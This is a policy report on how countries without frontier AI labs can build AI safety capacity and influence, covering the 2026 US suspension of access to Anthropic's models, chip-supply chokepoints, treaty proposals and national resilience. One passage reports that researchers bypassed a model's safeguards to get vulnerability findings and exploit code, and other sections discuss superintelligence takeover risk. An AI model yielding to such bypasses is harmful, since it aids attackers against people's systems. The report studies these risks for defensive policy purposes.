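# How countries without frontier AI labs can build credible AI safety capacity and influence

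## Countries without a frontier AI lab: terms and starting position

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Other countries use these systems and share the risks if they fail or someone misuses them, but have little say in how the developers build and release them. AI safety is the work of finding and reducing such risks. Governments outside the United States and China can contribute by testing models, writing technical standards, helping to verify agreements, forming coalitions and preparing their own institutions. Their success depends partly on their starting resources, which are uneven and in some respects very limited.

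### Frontier and non-frontier states

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so the threshold moves with every major release. A frontier lab is a company that develops such models, for example OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute Brookings, describes the leading Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) as near-frontier. If the definition excluded near-frontier models, the United States might be the only country with a frontier lab.

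A non-frontier state is a country with no frontier lab under its effective jurisdiction, meaning that its authorities cannot in practice make such a company change or withhold a model. A middle power is a non-frontier state with substantial institutions, industry or diplomatic weight. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) describes middle powers in much the same way, as countries that lack the great powers' control over whether and how AI gets built but, unlike the poorest countries, have working economies and bureaucracies that AI could transform.

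The United Kingdom is the hardest country to classify. Google DeepMind is based in London, and British law covers its offices and staff there. But Alphabet, Google's American parent company, owns it, and a US order to Alphabet could apply to DeepMind's models wherever the researchers work. Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, counts DeepMind's research as Google's in its ranking of organisations and credits Britain with only one notable model for 2025. Britain is a non-frontier state by this test, though it has an unusual amount of frontier expertise.

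France has a company, Mistral, that trains its own general-purpose models, but Mistral's small size raises doubts about whether it is capable enough to count as a frontier lab. Stanford HAI estimates Mistral's annualised revenue at about $400 million, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI, but warns that such estimates are only directional. Brookings adds that Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers, and has moved into hosting other companies' models. Canada, like France, is a middle power, but it is easier to classify. It attracted almost as much private AI investment as France in 2025 and also has one notable model.

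Among countries without a frontier lab, South Korea comes closest to having one. Stanford HAI counts five notable Korean models for 2025, four of them from LG AI Research, as many as China's DeepSeek produced. But a notable model need not be a frontier model. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the underlying list, selects models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates. Brookings judges that Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese systems. South Korea therefore still counts as a non-frontier country, but that could change, because its government is backing several domestic consortia in a competition to build foundation models.

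### Money, computing power and models

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. About 83% of that went to companies in the United States, under 4% to companies in China, and about 13% to companies in all other countries combined.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) | Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | Notable models, 2025 (Brookings) |
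|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 50 | 59 |
| China | 12.4 | 30 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 1 | – |
| France | 4.4 | 1 | – |
| Canada | 4.3 | 1 | – |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 5 | 8 |

The two columns of model counts probably differ because the models were counted at different times. Stanford HAI used a 12 February 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's list, and Epoch keeps adding older models to it. Brookings, writing in September, took its higher figures from South Korea's science ministry. The ranking is the same in both columns.

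The Chinese investment figure certainly understates national effort because it leaves out state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which are state investment funds that serve government priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Counting state money would not close the gap between the middle powers and the United States. That gap is also widening, as private AI investment grew by 160% in the United States in 2025 and by 7% in Europe.

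In the table, South Korea had less than a third of Britain's private investment but produced five times as many notable models, so private investment alone does not determine a country's output. Industrial groups such as LG can pay for research out of their own revenue, which start-up funding figures don't include.

Capital spending, the money companies put into data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, is larger again. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own forecasts for 2026 as of the end of October: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, which *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Not all of it buys AI capacity; of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in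 the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division.

Even after a generous discount, the four American firms far outspend public programmes. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract €20 billion or more from private investors. At their third-quarter rate, the four firms spend €30 billion in about two weeks.

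Countries with frontier labs also depend on some of those without them. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that few suppliers control and buyers cannot quickly replace, and several of AI's chokepoints are in non-frontier places. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. American firms also rely on European lithography machines and Korean memory chips. The governments concerned may not be able to use these positions without hurting themselves.

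### The June 2026 suspension of access

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly access to a frontier model can end. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June.

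Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, explains that the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

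The government's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, broadly supports this account. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department formally imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban. It used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. For a company without a licence, the effect was the same as a ban. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

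The two sides disagree about the grounds for the directive. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it gave the same tasks to weaker models, both its own and competitors', and that many found the same vulnerabilities and all could write the exploit code. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and had not needed the multi-department review that a licence application would get (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have had little basis for judging between the two accounts.

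Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named entities, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still discussing with the government when its foreign security partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

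Losing one company's newest models for nineteen days was a modest loss, since older ones kept running. Other governments were alarmed because they had no part in the decision. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described frontier access as critical infrastructure. Researchers at the University of Surrey later advised mid-sized countries to negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

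The order may have been unlawful. Harvard Law Review argues that it is "a considerable stretch" to treat prompting a model as an export of the technology, because the user never receives the model's parameters or code. A company filed suit on that basis on 23 June. Even if the order was unlawful, a hospital or bank abroad loses access to the model on the day of the letter, long before a court rules. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has the tools to limit the spread of their models.

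### Capacity, credibility and influence

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI, whatever its official name. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the Commerce Department. Some of these institutes cooperate through NAAIMES, a network for the science of measuring AI. The institutes' main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be prevented from doing. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report included two simple evaluations. One tested whether Fable 5 added any dangerous ability to what people could already get, by giving the same tasks to weaker models. The other tested a safeguard by running the reported bypass against a new filter, which blocked it in over 99% of cases. To evaluate a model before its developer releases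 it, an institute needs permission, called pre-deployment access.

Institutes are usually what people have in mind when they speak of a country's "AI safety capacity", but that phrase can run three things together:

- Capacity is the staff, money, tools, access and legal mandate that let a state do a task itself.
- Credibility is the degree to which other governments, developers and the public have reason to rely on what a state's institutions say.
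- Influence is a change in what a developer or another government does that would not have happened otherwise.

Britain shows that the first two can exist without much of the third. Its institute was skilled and respected enough for Anthropic to include it among the outside bodies that attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. But according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, the company declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before its release on 1 September, although it gave access to similar American organisations. Access is the part of capacity that the developer supplies. The institute's expertise did not guarantee it, and the British government could not make Anthropic provide it. One refusal does not establish a policy, and a newspaper report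 is weaker evidence than a statement from either party.

The European Union is closer to the reverse, with influence that comes from its number of customers and technical capacity that lags behind. Brookings credits it with changing the behaviour of large American technology companies, because they want to sell in its market, but complains that Europe has built far too little capability of its own.

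### Three views of where to put the effort

Some people want non-frontier states to pressure frontier developers through market rules, procurement, supply-chain leverage and joint diplomacy. They argue that the gravest risks come from decisions inside a few companies, and that a country cannot protect itself from those risks by preparing at home.

Others put domestic strength ahead of changing what the developers do. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the race still open to middle powers is to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies, using imported models and durable arrangements for access to them. Brookings shares the concern with resilience but is warier of imports. It wants middle powers to pool money for computing, training runs and testing, so that no single supplier or government can halt their most important systems.

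The remaining view is that states without frontier labs can serve as neutral testers and verifiers. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that because even developers cannot fully explain how their models reach an output, oversight has to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure, which gives authority to whoever runs those procedures. Since the United States and China cannot credibly check each other's claims, Tran expects technically able countries with ties to both, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, to gain influence as go-betweens. Britain's experience in September casts some doubt on this view, because a go-between can't verify claims without something to inspect.

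A government could pursue all three at once, but skilled people are scarce and the views imply different first hires. The views differ on three questions that evidence can at least narrow. The first is whether a country without a lab can test a frontier model well enough for anyone to rely on the result. The second is whether standards and market rules change what developers do everywhere or only what they sell in one jurisdiction. The third is whether a coalition of middle powers would hold together if the United States disapproved, since many of its likely members already belong to Pax Silica, the US supply-chain initiative. All three views also depend on a state being able to build a competent technical institution in a few years, starting from little. The transition economies of Central and Eastern Europe, which moved from central planning to markets after 1989, tried this in science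 and technology policy, with mixed results.

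## The case for outside pressure on frontier developers

The argument for outside pressure has four premises. The first is that the gravest risks from AI arise while companies are developing it, and that these risks cross borders. The second is that the states where the development happens will not restrain themselves on their own. The third is that other countries hold things the developers need. The fourth is that if those countries acted together to use this leverage, the developers and their governments would change course.

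The most committed supporters of outside pressure are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people and acts on its own. Conjecture, an AI safety company, and ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, have developed the most detailed proposals for what countries without frontier labs could do about it.

### Risks that begin in development

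Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that testing models shortly before release is far from enough to deal with the danger. Engineers grow a model from data instead of writing it line by line, so they don't know how it works inside. Miotti cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand maybe three percent of what happens in these systems.

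A dangerous ability can therefore exist inside a company before a foreign regulator has any product to inspect. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model was so good at cyberattacks. It already existed by then, so everyone else's safety from such attacks depended on how well Anthropic guarded it.

A country's distance from frontier labs does not protect it if the danger is loss of control over AI. The *Summary* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California describes the creation of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to the security of every state. The full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. The agreement would postpone superintelligence, potentially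 for decades.

An earlier paper from the Conjecture and ControlAI project, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), considers what a race to superintelligence would mean for a middle power. It predicts that the race will end with one superpower dominating everyone else, a trailing superpower attacking before it loses, or humans losing control of the technology. A middle power could ally itself with one side, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". This would turn out well only if its patron won the race, avoided a war, kept control of its AI, and then respected the sovereignty of an ally that could no longer resist it.

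This reasoning depends on AI becoming able to do most AI research itself. If progress stalls before that, the paper predicts other harms, such as new weapons, mass unemployment and large-scale manipulation, but gives no detailed forecast. A government can do more at home about those harms than about a superintelligence, so the argument for pressuring developers is weaker in that case.

### Why the developing states might not restrain themselves

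*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* attributes the race to a feedback loop. Once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, the best system produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. A superpower that paused could fall behind permanently.

Sceptics of a pause make a similar point. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it had public support and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. In response, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

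That example comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game-theory paper that argues self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. A talk on treaty design, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, gives one reason why. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its opponents, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builders along with everyone else. A government that believed this would see little point in winning the race. Miotti admits that most policymakers do not take the danger seriously yet, and that Washington has minimal interest in international cooperation.

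### What other countries hold

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). But American developers depend on foreign suppliers at chokepoints in the chip supply chain, and some of those suppliers would be much harder to replace than others.

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all of them. To produce this light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each of them twice, and heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius (Dylan, *Challenges to Chokepoints*). Developing this took tens of billions of dollars. In *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026)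 expect that a replacement would take years, because a rival would also have to recreate skills that engineers have built up over decades. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is less reassuring for supporters of outside pressure, because it suggests that superpowers could probably build domestic supply chains in "a handful of years".

China has no EUV equipment, but the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that the country already makes small amounts of near-frontier chips, at a higher cost, with ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines.

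An embargo on new EUV machines would also be slow to affect AI developers. ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung, so Taiwan and South Korea would suffer before AI developers in California did. The machines already in the chipmakers' factories would also keep working. Withdrawing maintenance would probably work faster, because ASML's engineers work alongside the machines and, as Dylan points out, some of the repairs can only be learned from experience.

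Air and glass absorb EUV light, so ASML's EUV machines guide it through a vacuum with mirrors made of hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. Only Zeiss, in Germany, makes these mirrors. They are probably about as hard to replace as the machine itself, which gives Germany leverage over ASML. The United States also has leverage, because the light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and ASML builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

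AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory placed beside them, to keep them supplied with data. Shastry's *The Countries Behind AI's Chokepoints* names two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, as the main suppliers. South Korea's position is weaker than the Dutch one because an American company, Micron, also makes this memory. New memory factories take years to build, but the United States would be expanding an industry it already has.

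**Materials.** Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints its pattern. Three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, dominate the supply, according to ORF America's *Beyond ASML*. Chipmakers use up photoresist continually, so a cut-off would affect them sooner than an embargo on machines. It is uncertain how long they would need to find a replacement, but few firms outside Japan have the expertise to make the EUV grades.

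### What Washington could do in return

The main American countermeasure is the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US Commerce Department control goods made abroad with American technology or software. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* explains that ASML is a Dutch company, but the technology behind its monopoly comes from both sides of the Atlantic. American design software extends Washington's reach to most other parts of the chip industry.

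Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested how much leverage ASML gives the Dutch by interviewing former senior Dutch and American officials who had negotiated between 2022 and 2024 over sales of DUV immersion machines to China. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Dutch imposed controls in June. China's share of ASML's sales kept rising, from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. In October 2023 Washington extended its own controls to some of the less advanced Dutch machines, and the Dutch brought their rules into line in 2024.

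Throughout the talks, the United States could have used the foreign direct product rule, which one official called a "pistol on the table". It held back mainly to protect its alliances. None of the former US officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

This is direct evidence that a chokepoint does not automatically bring influence. The evidence is limited because former officials have little reason to admit that they were afraid, and because the talks were about restricting China, not about a Dutch threat to cut off the United States.

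The American rule is also limited, because it can forbid ASML to sell to China but can't force it to sell to TSMC. If the Netherlands withheld machines, Washington would have to retaliate by cutting off the parts and software ASML needs, which would stop production of machines that American chip designers also depend on. Dylan calls the likely result "mutually assured destruction at best", in which ASML would lose its business. Sim and colleagues add that the Netherlands relies on the United States for security and access to the financial system, so Washington could extend the dispute beyond chips.

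The United States could also use Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds, for example with tariffs. Brookings warns that Washington could invoke it over semiconductors and chipmaking equipment if middle powers organised independently, even if they threatened no one. Washington could also attach licence conditions to advanced AI processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use security relationships to discourage countries from taking part.

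South Korea and Japan are exposed to all of these measures. A tariff on their memory chips or materials would also raise American companies' costs, so withholding processors from them is probably the stronger threat. Brookings concludes that middle powers should not use their supply-chain positions to apply pressure at all.

The Dutch do stand up to Washington, but for commercial reasons. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, urged the State Department to press them over ASML's plans to ship more advanced equipment to China. IO+'s *Government clashes with US over strict ASML export rules* (2026) reports that in May the Dutch government was opposing the MATCH Act, a US bill that would push it to restrict ASML's maintenance work in China. Kroet's *US semiconductors bill risks harming ASML, Dutch trade minister says* (2026) reports that the trade minister,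 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected to the bill's reach beyond American borders. The Netherlands was protecting ASML's sales, whereas a campaign to restrain AI development would ask it to give up sales.

### What Conjecture and ControlAI ask states to do

Dylan sets three conditions for real leverage. The stronger country must be unable to replace what it would lose, it must lose more than the country applying the pressure, and the weaker country must be able to survive the retaliation. The Netherlands alone does not meet them. A group of countries might, because it could share the losses, and the Conjecture and ControlAI paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, builds on that idea. It proposes a binding agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China:

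1. States sign, but the agreement only takes effect once the signatories represent at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population.
2. Members then put comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. Alongside this they promote a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty.
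3. If an outsider crosses an agreed red line in AI research, all members impose the matching penalty together. Penalties start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The last step would open the way to military force. The paper's justification is that nuclear deterrence can settle into a stable balance, whereas the first country to automate AI research would gain a lead that nobody could close.

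The threshold is meant to protect early members by letting them show one another that they are willing to act before having to antagonise a superpower or make large sacrifices. The population half of the test is harder to pass. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people, so the agreement would need India or several other populous countries.

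After that, the harm would increase sharply. Unless the United States or China joined, members would lose export sales and much of their access to frontier AI services, and they would face retaliation. Acting together would spread the retaliation across the group but wouldn't remove it.

The paper predicts that the coalition will become more attractive as it grows, since members would gain trade and countries outside it would lose more. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would be isolated. The paper acknowledges that this depends on timing, because even a complete economic blockade may not stop a superpower that already believes superintelligence is within reach.

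No country has tried such an agreement on AI, and the precedents cited for it, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, are only partly comparable. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the non-proliferation treaty, while this plan has to begin without the support of either of today's superpowers.

### No way back, and rewards for leaving

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, calls the paper "admirably honest" about what it would take to change frontier development from outside, but thinks this honesty shows that the plan is unworkable. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he describes the plan as "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that offers great rewards for defection.

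If ten countries embargoed American developers, the first to give in could regain access to American AI and win new orders from customers that the other nine still refused to supply. Washington could offer each country such a deal separately. Some advisers already want middle powers to use their leverage for a deal of this kind. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that they secure access to frontier AI, and then ensure that any superintelligence "refuses to crush middle powers".

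Each government is warier of joining because it can't easily restore trust with its main ally after a break, even if the coalition fails a year later. Leicht grants that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but says that using it would be "economically suicidal". He would rather have safety advocates work on national AI strategies.

This objection can be partly answered. The plan has stages, and a coalition could stop at trade restrictions without imposing embargoes. MIRI's draft treaty includes procedures for amendment, dispute settlement and orderly withdrawal, which a middle-power agreement could copy. The withdrawal procedure would give a member a legal exit, though it wouldn't repair the member's relations with Washington.

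A coalition could also deter members from leaving, for instance by cutting defectors off from shared supplies. MIRI argues that a group controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could be effective even if some countries didn't join. But that group would almost certainly need the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and own most of the cloud. Middle powers alone would have much less to offer a member considering leaving.

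The best answer to the problem of defection is that the favourable trade deal a defector gains is worth little if a race to superintelligence probably ends in catastrophe or in permanent domination. This argument persuades only governments that already believe the danger is large and near. If a government puts the risk at 1% and the cost of an American embargo at several percent of GDP, its partners know it has an obvious reason to take the deal.

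Calls from inside the AI companies to slow down have weakened the premise that developers will not restrain themselves. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training runs.

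So at least one leading developer is now willing to slow down. But voluntary restraint has achieved little so far. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei is asking for laws that would bind every frontier lab, which fits the view that no company can hold back for long by itself. He opposes a general pause, so his programme stops well short of the ban that ControlAI wants.

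These proposals give other countries a more modest goal to press for. A coalition could ask for outside testing of frontier models, which a leading developer already supports, without threatening an embargo. The remaining obstacle is the US government. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". Leicht warns that American safety advocates already have to answer accusations of importing European rules, so open pressure from abroad could make that opposition harder to overcome.

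## The case for national resilience and shared capability first

Better defences at home are worth the money whether AI turns out to be only moderately dangerous or worse, which is the strongest reason for countries without frontier labs to secure themselves before trying to influence others. An embargo on American developers, by contrast, appeals only to a government that already believes catastrophe is likely. A hospital that fixes its software quickly is safer from attackers, whichever company built the AI they use, and a government can order that work without permission from Washington or Beijing.

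Anton Leicht, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace fellow who criticized the embargo plan, has made the fullest case for putting national resilience and shared capability first. His position changed during 2026. In January he urged AI safety advocates to stop trying to influence frontier development from abroad, and by June he was estimating the cost of a frontier lab that middle powers would own together.

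### Leicht's argument in January 2026

Leicht wrote his January essay for safety advocates, not ministers. He wanted to settle where a small movement should use its people and money in middle powers.

Leicht first considers the record of outside influence, which he thinks is poor. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, reflects what people believed about AI in 2023, and the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing it. Leicht thinks well of the safety chapter in the code of practice that accompanies the law, but he expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to ask the US administration for help. He also suspects that most of the powerful people in AI haven't heard of the campaign for international "red lines" at the United Nations.

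Leicht argues that foreign rules work best when few people are paying attention, because mid-level officials can settle the details and companies can build their compliance systems before politicians take an interest. His example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. AI is now too prominent for anyone to repeat this quietly. Since he wrote, Anthropic's chief executive has asked Washington, though not Brussels, for binding rules on frontier labs, so resistance from developers is less uniform than Leicht assumed.

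Leicht next argues that outside pressure damages safety advocates' credibility, because they must ask a government to use its limited leverage over the United States for the benefit of the whole world. He says this makes them look willing to trade away the national interest, and that governments then stop listening to them on subjects they understand better than most officials, such as defence against misuse. Some organisations have changed course but keep their distance from the rest of the movement. Leicht's argument about credibility is plausible, but it rests on his own experience of the policy world, and he gives no example of a ministry that turned a group away for this reason.

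He then names three dangers that a middle power can work on at home.

Criminals and terrorists who misuse AI may attack rich countries with slow governments early on. A frightened US government might respond by regulating the models. European governments can't do that effectively, so Leicht expects them to pay for developing defences, and other countries could use those defences too.

**Economic disempowerment.** If AI replaces workers in Germany, income moves from them to American AI companies. The US government can tax those companies and redistribute the money, but the German government mostly can't. In a June interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht guessed that when income shifts from labour to capital, a government might lose half or more of the tax it collected on that income. He recommends higher corporate income tax, more flexible labour markets, subsidies for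 junior jobs and screening of foreign bids for advanced factories. He admits that "there is no good answer" if AI ends up doing every job.

**Instability.** A country that gains advanced AI early may attack while it has the advantage, and a rival may attack before falling behind. A middle power in economic collapse might also try to halt AI development by withholding chip supplies, regardless of the harm to itself. Sound national strategies would make such desperate acts less likely. Of the three, this is the least suited to domestic work, because no country can write its neighbours' strategies.

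### Defences against attack

Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld from general release in April, shows why cyber defence comes first on most lists of priorities. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic claims that Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology firms and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. These organisations could use the model to repair their systems, while most other countries had to wait.

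ORF Middle East reports that Singapore's central bank called in the heads of major banks to discuss the risk, and that a minister told parliament on 5 May not to assume "early access to every frontier model".

A government without early access can still shorten the time between the release of a fix and its installation. It can list the software that its hospitals, power companies and banks depend on, replace whatever no longer receives updates, and set deadlines for installing urgent fixes. In 2017 the self-spreading program WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. AI that finds and exploits flaws faster would leave less time to install fixes.

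Some attacks will succeed anyway, so countries also need people ready to respond. Chatham House proposes cross-border rapid response teams and more sharing of threat information, both through the network in which the EU, Britain, Kenya, Japan and others already discuss AI risks. It also suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain host emergency channels between governments. Most of these measures would cost far less than a computing centre, but the existing network was not built for political action.

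Similar reasoning applies to biosecurity. In the February essay *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects attackers to use stolen models, near-frontier open models or models with broken safeguards to help develop biological weapons. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so defenders have to intervene later in the process. A government can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. It can also test wastewater for early signs of an outbreak and stockpile protective equipment. These measures also help against natural epidemics.

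In his January essay, Leicht proposed developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology and tying the work to Europe's rearmament. He didn't estimate the cost, which leaves a gap in the case for resilience, because a finance ministry can't weigh a programme against alternatives unless it knows the price.

### Continuity when access stops

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht advises middle powers to import frontier AI and to prepare for three kinds of trouble with their suppliers, including rising prices and rationing. A country can limit price rises by writing contracts and software that let it switch models. Suppliers may also ration access by diverting scarce computing power to their own training runs or to customers at home. Countries can't store AI output as they store oil, so Leicht recommends spreading demand across data centres in several countries.

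The last is a complete cut-off. In February Leicht called this a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's reputation. Four months later the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. As precautions, Leicht proposed secure domestic data centres for national security work and a weaker model from a close ally, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback.

Chatham House wants governments to set aside money and negotiate with alternative suppliers before they need them. Brookings suggests joint stocks of advanced chips, software that can move between cloud providers, and open-weight models in reserve. An open-weight model running on chips the country already owns is the closest thing to a stockpile because it keeps working whatever the US government decides, but it needs skilled people to maintain it. Lawfare therefore recommends a permanent laboratory that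 practises adapting leading open-weight models and distilling capable ones, which means training a smaller model to copy a larger one.

Leicht's preferred protection is to trade computing power for access. A country would build data centres for an American lab, and the lab would promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. If Washington then proposed to restrict exports, the lab would have a commercial reason to lobby for an exemption. The host would need to deliver, within one to two years, about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

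No country had such a guarantee when Leicht spoke in June, and one would not have helped that month. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for Americans as well, so the shutdown would not have broken a promise of equal treatment. The deal protects against commercial favouritism better than against a security scare.

### Four "sovereign AI" strategies

These precautions do not settle how closely a country should tie itself to a superpower. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four "sovereign AI" strategies, meaning strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests.

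A country can specialise, aiming to become indispensable in one or two parts of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML's lithography machines. This takes heavy investment and a correct guess about what AI will need in ten years, and the country then has to keep what it has built. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain, and wants governments to have the power to block such sales.

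The United Arab Emirates chose to align with the United States. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, and offered capital and energy in return for advanced models and infrastructure. Chatham House believes that it negotiated from strength and won substantial concessions. Leicht disagrees, and told 80,000 Hours that the UAE "couldn't ask for much" because persuading Washington to export the chips at all was already difficult. The June order applied to all foreign nationals, so the Emiratis got no exemption for their alignment.

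EU members share sovereignty by pooling money for supercomputers and research and by adopting common rules. A bloc is harder to isolate than a single country. But Chatham House does not expect the EU to become a leader in frontier AI, and EU members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies and models.

Japan hedges by using Nvidia chips, American cloud services and American frontier models while also working with domestic companies such as SoftBank and paying for Japanese-language models for government use. Hedging offers the most direct protection against a cut-off, since some systems would keep running if one supplier stopped service. It is also technically demanding, because officials have to make products from competing suppliers work together. They can still become locked in gradually through data formats and staff training. Small or poor countries may not have enough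 engineers for this approach.

A country can combine these strategies, as the Netherlands does by specialising while sharing sovereignty through the EU. But all four are mainly about control over supply, so a government could follow any of them well and still have hospitals running unpatched software.

### Modular sovereignty

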